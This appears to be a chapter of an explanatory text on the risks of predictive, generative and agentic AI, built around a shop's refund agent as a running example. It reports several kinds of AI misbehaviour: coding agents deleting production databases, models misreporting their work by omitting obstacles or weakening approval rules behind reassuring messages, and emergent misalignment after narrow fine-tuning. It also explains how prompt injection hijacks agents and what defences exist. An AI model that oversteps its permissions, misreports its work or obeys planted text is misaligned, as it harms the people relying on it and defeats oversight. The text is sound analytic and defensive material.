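Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that helped staff decide which benefit applications to investigate. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists three assessments of its impact and ethics. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of their 2025 investigation, the city found bias in testing and revised the model, but some biases, including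 one against women, remained in a live pilot. Amsterdam dropped the system. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, reports that the city had found it neither fair nor effective.

The city had followed much of the standard advice, but it still needed a trial on real applications to learn that the model was not good enough. One failed project does not show that a fair welfare model is impossible.

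### Predictions that change outcomes

The California committee's paper describes a hospital that trained models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to identify those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients because they had died less often than other patients. Their death rate was lower because hospitals automatically gave them more intensive care. If the hospital had followed the recommendation, these patients would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

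*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution, D, and looks for the weights, θ, with the lowest expected loss on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on a model with weights θ. The model's "performative risk" is then:

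PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is an example with its outcome, ℓ is the loss and E means the average. Changing θ affects the result through both the predictions and the outcomes that the bank later compares them with.

Perdomo and colleagues analyze a biased coin, and the same formulas fit the bank. Suppose 70% of a group of applicants would default if the bank gave them a neutral score of 50%, and every 10 points of predicted risk above that adds 2 points to their actual risk. The bank trains a model on old data and predicts that 70% will default. It raises interest rates, and 74% default. It retrains the model and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates settle at 75%, where retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable". An auditor who compared forecasts with defaults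 would find a perfect match, although the forecasts themselves caused 5 of the 75 points.

The stable model does not have the lowest performative risk. With squared loss, the risk is lowest when the model predicts about an 83% chance of default, after which about 77% of people default. That forecast is too high, but it pushes more people into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A bank that judged models only by their loss would prefer this model, and its customers would be worse off.

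Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss function has a suitable shape and outcomes don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. Otherwise it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any reaction, provided the algorithm updates as data arrive and its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model. Stability is useful to the bank, but it only means that the forecasts fit the outcomes they helped to produce. People may also respond deliberately. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their finances to get a better credit score. Programs that trade on predicted prices can create similar loops.

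The sepsis study may also have a loop. An alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders, so an alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They think the effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch and doctors already received alerts from the old version.

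### The comparison with people

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang and colleagues (2023), objects to a whole class of these systems. According to the California Assembly committee's paper, the researchers listed 47 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes, in eight fields that include criminal justice, welfare and finance. They concluded that such tools often fall well short of their promised benefits, and that developers and deployers should have to show that the tools are not harmful. Their criticism goes beyond bias because it judges the tools by their sellers' own promises. Epic's first sepsis model is a good example of a tool falling short of them.

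The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, writing that predicting social behaviour accurately "is not a solvable technology problem". How far that is true probably depends on what is being predicted. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends on events that haven't happened yet, while sepsis is mostly a fact about the patient's body now. Epic's second version did predict sepsis better. But a model can fail even when the answer already exists. Smart Check failed although Amsterdam's staff wanted to know whether an application was unlawful, which was also largely a matter of present fact.

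A common reply is that somebody has to make these decisions anyway, so the model should be compared with people, not with perfection. Staff who checked claims at random would find fraud in 1% of them, so the shop's 15% hit rate is a large improvement on random checks. But if experienced staff found fraud in 20% of the claims they picked, the shop would be worse off using the model unless it saved them a lot of time.

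The health-cost study gives the reply some support. Doctors saw the scores and could use their own judgement, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. A model with a better label would therefore have corrected more of the bias than the doctors did. But the doctors started from the biased scores, so the result doesn't show how they would have chosen without those scores. In the sepsis study, correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the site. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

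Predictive models should be compared with people, but saying so doesn't show that a model is better. Whoever wants to deploy the model should have to make the comparison, as Wang and colleagues' demand implies. The comparison should also cover what people do with the model's predictions. Toronto's officials, for example, could have overruled the beach model but never did.

### Small autonomy and wide reach

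Predictive models are relatively easy to test because their set of possible outputs is fixed. Epic's model returns a score from 0 to 100, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could check its performance at every possible threshold. A predictive model has very little autonomy, since it stops after returning a score.

A predictive model's authority depends on what the organisation connects to its score, which is partly why European law attaches extra duties to high-risk uses. The health-cost algorithm only partly fits the view of Abuadbba and colleagues that classic machine learning usually failed in localised, interpretable ways, because researchers traced its bias to one label but its effects were not localised. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year, and predicting cost was standard across the industry.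 The same choice of label can affect patients in every hospital that buys the software, many more than a single biased doctor would see.

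## Generative models

A language model contains something close to a predictive model. For any text, it computes how likely each token in a fixed list is to come next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Software makes the model generative by picking one of those tokens, adding it to the text and running the model again until the reply is complete.

### From probabilities to a reply

The model first gives each token i on its list a score, zᵢ. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

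pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over every token on the list, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set. The software then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose the shop's model has drafted "Your refund will arrive within five" and, to keep the sums short, only three tokens can follow.

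| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| days | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| working | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| weeks | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

At a temperature of 1, about one draft in 11 promises the refund within five weeks. Two drafts from the same prompt will differ at this word about half the time, and they may differ more after it, because each chosen token becomes part of the model's input. For example, a draft that says "weeks" may then apologise for the wait.

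Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom write in *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* that the same input gives a different output each time. This is a slight exaggeration, since at temperatures near zero the software nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and repeated drafts are often identical. But a low temperature makes the drafts consistent without making them correct. If "weeks" had the highest score, the shop would get the wrong promise almost every time.

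### Too many outputs to test

Epic's sepsis model had only 101 possible scores, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even two sensible choices at each position would leave about 10³⁰ replies. Nobody can test every possible input to either kind of model, but the shop can decide in advance what will happen at each fraud score, and it can't do that for every letter a language model might write.

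Text is also harder to evaluate than a score. Researchers often use a second language model as the judge, but judges disagree. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4's ratings of how malicious some replies were had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a prompt produces a bad reply once in 1,000 draws, a tester who draws ten replies has a 99% chance of seeing no bad ones. The tests can also go out of date even if the shop changes nothing, because suppliers update their models. Van der Meulen and colleagues found that suppliers sometimes do this without adequate notice.

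### Fluent falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of randomly chosen false ones. Anyone can use a language model to sort them, by accepting each statement to which the model gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods:

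generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and their ratio is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from real frequencies. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model sorts 10% of statements wrongly, then, it will generate errors at least about 20% of the time. For facts with no pattern to learn, sorting is close to tossing a coin, and almost everything the model asserts about them will be false.

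Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many documents, but an ordinary person's may appear only in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if every document is accurate.

The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, discourage this. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B gets 65 right and 5 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 30. Most benchmarks would score A higher, 70 to 65. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and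 one gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 50%, the deduction is one point, and B wins 60 to 40. At 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure should not answer at that threshold, since answering would score an average of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point.

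The proof is stronger than the account of why hallucinations persist, though the proof applies to models fresh from pretraining, and further training can disrupt the calibration it depends on. The scoring rule does reward guessing, but that doesn't establish how many of a deployed model's falsehoods come from developers trying to raise scores. Some errors have simpler causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out before answering, counts letters reliably.

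No single error rate describes current models, because the rate depends on the questions and on what counts as an error. Model B is wrong on 5% of all questions but on 7% of those it answers. A test about Einstein and a test about people in obituaries would give very different results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) checked the factual claims that several leading models made in conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. Some models were more accurate on average than the people in the study, and others were far less accurate. A shop choosing a model would learn more from checking 200 of its own drafts than from a published average.

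### One model, many uses

The shop's fraud model can only score claims. A model that drafts refund letters can also draft a scammer's emails or explain a laboratory technique, and its developer can't list everything people will ask of it. Researchers therefore pick particular dangerous uses and measure how much the model helps with each.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025. They had to work out the methods themselves, choose materials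 from a stock list and do the work by hand, using a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, although chance could plausibly explain that gap. The group with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to watch than to read about.

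With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

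The conditions also differed from a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts. But the researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, so participants may have got more help than the public would have. The models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence against a large boost for untrained people using mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about today's models or trained biologists.

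Language models are better suited to persuasion, because text can persuade people directly, without anyone having to turn it into skilled hand movements. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

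| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

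Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. A model that hallucinates fluently could therefore persuade people about as well as an accurate one.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, AI raised the average gift by 21p, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7p. A pound is a small stake, though. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new gift. The changes in opinion also faded. In the conversations that the researchers followed up after five to ten months, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

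The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. The human persuaders might have done better face to face or with people who already trusted them, so a single conversation probably matters less than the headline comparison suggests. The experiments did not test what happens when a person talks to the same persuasive system every day.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one job. They expect this to change how the model does that job and little else. Betley and colleagues (2025) found an exception when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security weaknesses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data covered 6,000 requests for Python code.

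Betley and colleagues then asked the model about other subjects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. The training examples included no instructions to do this. The effect is known as emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system. The original test used eight open-ended questions and a second model as judge. A reply counted as misaligned if the judge scored it above 50 out of 100 for coherence, which excluded nonsense, and below 30 for alignment.

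Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and found that it didn't depend on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Correct advice in the same fields didn't have this effect, so the wrong answers caused it, not fine-tuning itself. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

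To explain it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most powerful one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious replies, and weakening it suppressed such replies in the fine-tuned models. On this account, a model learns from its pretraining text how different kinds of characters write, and training on bad answers strengthens the kind that would give them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models and traced the features to web documents about villains and domination.

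Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data, and found that closer prompts drew more malicious replies after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing the format of the fine-tuning data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut the rate of misaligned replies by 52.5% on average.

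The correlation is probably weaker for any single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged malice over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the model's best-fitting layer. But other work also finds that the effect is uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's state before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads most strongly to prompts that share the training task. For instance, a model trained on bad tutoring is most misaligned when it tutors, even in other subjects.

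The two accounts may be compatible. The persona features plausibly cause the behaviour, since changing them changes it, while closeness to the training data helps predict where it will appear. However, the evidence counts against a complete change of character that affects every reply equally.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the reported effect comes from quirks of the datasets and tests. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and scored them for eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, excluding items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. The effect therefore seems real, although its size depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs. Two models with nearly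 the same overall rate of misalignment could also misbehave in quite different ways, which a single score would not show.

If the shop fine-tuned a model on its old refund letters, it would probably test the result on refund letters, and could miss this kind of fault. The shop shouldn't assume its model has the fault, though, since Wang and colleagues found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only in limited circumstances. Once found, the fault can also be easy to fix. About 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in the team's model trained on insecure code.

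### From a draft to a promise

Suppose the model drafts a letter offering the customer with the cracked kettle £80 and a free replacement, when the shop owes her £40. The letter does harm only if an employee sends it, or relies on it and orders the replacement.

Staff review protects customers only if staff read the drafts carefully. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 drafts, 100 contain a false promise. If staff catch 90 of these, the other ten reach customers. If staff send the drafts unread, or trust them because they are well written, the number approaches 100. One executive whom van der Meulen and colleagues interviewed described a rule that employees may use generative AI only if they have the expertise to challenge its output.

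In some uses, nobody reviews the model's output before it reaches people. A chatbot that talks to customers directly can't make payments, but it can promise a refund on a kettle, and the customer may buy a second one because of that promise. A persuasive chatbot can change a customer's mind during the conversation, before any employee has seen it. Harm can also come from what people put into the system. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint, including her address and an account of her burns, into a public chatbot has disclosed that information before the model responds.

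## Single agents that use tools

An agent acts on its own output, without needing a person to send it or act on it as a drafted letter does. Once the shop connects the model to its payment service and runs it in a loop, the model can make a payment based on a wrong figure before any employee has seen the figure.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle writes in and the refund agent takes the claim. The harness, the software that runs the loop, builds the model's first input from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of each tool. This agent has three tools. One looks up orders, one issues refunds and one hands the case to an employee.

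The model generates text that sketches a plan (find the order, check it, pay) and ends with a request to look up the order number the customer gave. The harness checks that the request has the right format and that the agent may read orders. It then runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input: one kettle, £40, delivered on Tuesday, no earlier refund. The model uses this longer input to generate a request to refund £40. The harness checks that the amount is within the agent's £50 limit and passes the request to the payment service, which issues the refund and returns a confirmation. On the last pass, the model writes a short message to the customer and requests no more tools, so the harness stops the loop.

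*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) represents such a system as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the harness and E is the environment, meaning everything the agent's actions can change. Here the environment includes the order database and the shop's bank account. At turn t the environment is in state sₜ, and the model receives only the information about that state that the harness passes to it. If the harness permits and carries out the model's request, the environment moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁. The same model therefore carries different risks in different harnesses.

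The model's weights are fixed, so it can use the order details on the last pass only because the harness keeps supplying the earlier text. Some agents also save notes for later jobs, and a wrong note can cause mistakes in those jobs. If the agent wrongly records that the shop always refunds delivery charges on kettles, it may refund too much on every kettle from then on. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, list false or planted memories among the risks that agents add to those of a language model alone.

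### From a wrong sentence to a wrong record

Suppose the model misreads the price and writes £400. In a letter, the mistake would only be a wrong sentence, but in a refund request it becomes a wrong payment as soon as the harness runs the tool. The £50 limit would stop this refund, but not a £40 refund on somebody else's order, because it checks the amount and not the person.

The harm depends partly on whether the shop can undo the action. Staff can restore an overwritten address from a log, but may never recover money sent to a stranger. Bisconti and colleagues cite press reports of much larger losses. A coding agent made by the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database with records for more than 1,200 executives and companies during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Another coding agent reportedly deleted the production database of the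 company PocketOS, along with the backups that would normally be used to restore it.

Mistakes can also happen at the observing step. Say the payment service sends the £40, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives an error message, tries again and pays twice. Trying again was reasonable given the text the model had. The shop can prevent this, however the model behaves, by giving each claim a unique reference and having the payment service refuse a second payment with the same reference.

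The agent's own account of the job is weak evidence that the job went well. Bisconti and colleagues point out that a model can produce a reassuring message while weakening an approval rule or falsifying a training record, so their benchmark grades only the files an agent leaves behind. OpenAI found a related fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as reporting that the model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The shop would do better to check the agent's refunds against its bank statement than to rely on the agent's report.

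### Compounding errors

A refund takes three or four steps, but reconciling a year of refunds with the accounts might take a hundred. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the job succeeds only when every step does, then a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |
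| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would fail most 100-step jobs. To finish 90% of them, it could fail no more than about one step in 950.

The formula underestimates success if the agent can repair its mistakes. If it notices and fixes 80% of them, the effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.8%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. But the agent needs some sign that it has made a mistake. In programming, failed tests often provide one. In long-range planning, there may be nothing to check a plan against, and Reid and colleagues note that early errors compound over every later step. Some mistakes, such as paying the wrong person, also can't be fixed by trying again.

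The formula is also wrong when the outcomes of steps are correlated. Suppose the agent never fails on half the shop's jobs but fails 2% of steps on the other half. Its average failure rate at the start is still 1% per step. Over 100 steps, it completes all the easy jobs and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall, compared with the 37% that pⁿ gives. Correlation can also lower the completion rate. Reid and colleagues list losing track of a task over a long context as one of the faults of language models. If success per step fell from 99% to 98% halfway through a 100-step job, only 22% of jobs would succeed.

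### Time horizons

Real jobs rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure them by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, even if it finishes them in ten minutes.

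Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of METR's results. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far into the task it has got. If λ is that failure rate, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is pⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is the t that makes S(t) equal 0.5, which is −ln(0.5)/λ. The 80% horizon is −ln(0.8)/λ. Dividing one by the other removes λ, so the ratio is the same for every agent:

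ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.223/0.693 ≈ 0.32

The model also predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks should complete 49% of two-hour tasks. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

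METR's figures for two Anthropic models, about a year apart, allow a rough test.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon that Ord's ratio predicts | 80% horizon that METR gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | At least 5 h 09 min | 3 h 06 min |

Ord considered the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error. The gap for Mythos Preview is harder to dismiss. Its 80% horizon is at most 19% of its 50% horizon, and less if the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, and other models show similar gaps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

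These numbers are less reliable than they look. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January, only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, so it had few tasks for measuring a 16-hour horizon. The 50% and 80% figures also come from a single curve with two parameters. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that doing better on very hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the whole curve.

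By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)ᵏ), in which s sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that every model had a k significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, and that people had about 0.37. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, which for Mythos Preview would be 2 hours 25 minutes if its 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours. METR's figure lies between this Weibull prediction and the constant-rate one, but much closer to the Weibull prediction.

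Curves that agree near 50% success can differ widely at high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under a Weibull curve as under the type of curve METR uses, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. The shop would need something like 99% reliability before letting an agent pay refunds unattended, so it should test the agent on many short refunds rather than estimate their failure rate from a 50% horizon.

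### Failure rates within a task

Hamilton's fit shows that success falls more slowly with task length than it would under a constant failure rate. Ord's title goes further and claims that the failure rate declines during a task, as if agents became more reliable as they worked. But the mixture of easy and hard jobs described above produces the same pattern. The agent's failure rate on hard jobs stays at 2% per step, but by step 100 most of the jobs still running are easy ones, so the average failure rate among them has dropped to about 0.2%. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

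The preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this difficulty applies to all curves of these two kinds. The curve can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures success against task length. Repeated runs of the same task do give some information about this. Suppose two agents each have a 50% success rate on single runs of 30-minute tasks. One always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, so it will succeed twice in a row on 50% of them. The other has an even chance on every task, so it will succeed twice in a row on only 25%.

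Zhao proposes a way to test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed in two runs of a 30-minute task as in one run of an equally difficult 60-minute task, since e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt). The share of 30-minute tasks that the agent solves in both of two runs should therefore match the share of 60-minute tasks that it solves in a single run, even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the failure rate falls during a task, the matching single-run tasks should be longer than 60 minutes, and if it rises, they should be shorter.

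Zhao applied the test to METR's records and found no model whose 95% interval lay wholly on the falling side. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the intervals from runs started at different times lay wholly on the rising side. The newer data were less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models had an interval wholly on the rising side.

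The test depends on assumptions that can't be checked against METR's records, including that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If they are harder, a rising rate may reflect the tasks rather than any change in the agent as it works. Even so, the claim that agents get steadier is unproven, and Ord's revision is better read as a description of results across many tasks. Running agents on the same task cut to several lengths, as Zhao proposes, would test the claim more directly.

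### Newer readings

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers the abilities that matter for AI research. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal's account gives no separate 80% figure, so it doesn't help to test Ord's ratio.

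The update also included tasks that are hard to grade automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's figures for its own research are much lower. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents finished 46% of assignments lasting two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours, up from 13%. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving about 21% for the longer assignments in October and about 5% in March. Success again fell more slowly than that, but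 the assignments varied a great deal, and mixing them could produce this pattern by itself. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing software to serve models.

On these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real work is around two to four hours, not a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice because they favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. Errors in METR's human timings probably don't account for the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic timing error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, and the gap here is about tenfold. But the two measures count different things, since an agent can fail OpenAI's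 by needing one word of clarification from a researcher. Naam's conclusion is therefore plausible for unattended work but less so for an agent that can ask questions.

### Text that acts as an instruction

Other people can also cause an agent to make mistakes by putting text where the agent will read it. This is called prompt injection.

A conventional payment program keeps commands and data apart. It stores a customer's message as data, and nothing in the message can make a properly written program issue a payment. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the results of its tools as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to give the shop's instructions priority, but this priority is a learned tendency that the software doesn't enforce. A sentence in the customer's message that is worded like an instruction can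 therefore affect the model's next output in much the same way as an instruction from the shop.

A customer's manipulative text may lead an agent to issue a refund, whereas a chatbot would only give a strange reply. The customer doesn't need to write to the agent directly, because the text could be on a web page or in a document that the agent opens during the job. If the agent saves the text in a note, it can also influence later jobs.

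An average success rate is a poor measure of this danger. If, for illustration, a planted instruction works once in 100 attempts, an attacker who submits 100 claims has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse the wording that worked. Unlike honest mistakes, these attempts are aimed at the shop's weak points. Any measured success rate for such attacks should therefore be reported with the number of attempts the attacker had and what the agent could do once hijacked.

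Su and colleagues review defences that filter what the agent reads, control what enters its memory and restrict how it calls tools. They find that these defences give partial protection and that most work in isolation. Bisconti and colleagues describe two designs that put some of the protection into the surrounding software. CaMeL separates the sequence of steps from the untrusted data. The shop could set the steps (look up the order, check it, refund it) before the agent reads the complaint, so that the complaint could supply an order number but couldn't add a step. Fides tracks where information came from and limits where it may go. For instance, it could stop a customer's message from determining which account receives the refund.

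Such designs restrict the agent, because it often has to read a message to find out what the sender wants. The more the shop decides beforehand, the fewer unusual requests the agent can handle. Limiting the agent's authority is cruder but often cheaper. If the refund tool can return at most £50, and only to the card that paid for the order, a hijacked agent can still waste money, but it can't send the shop's takings to a stranger.

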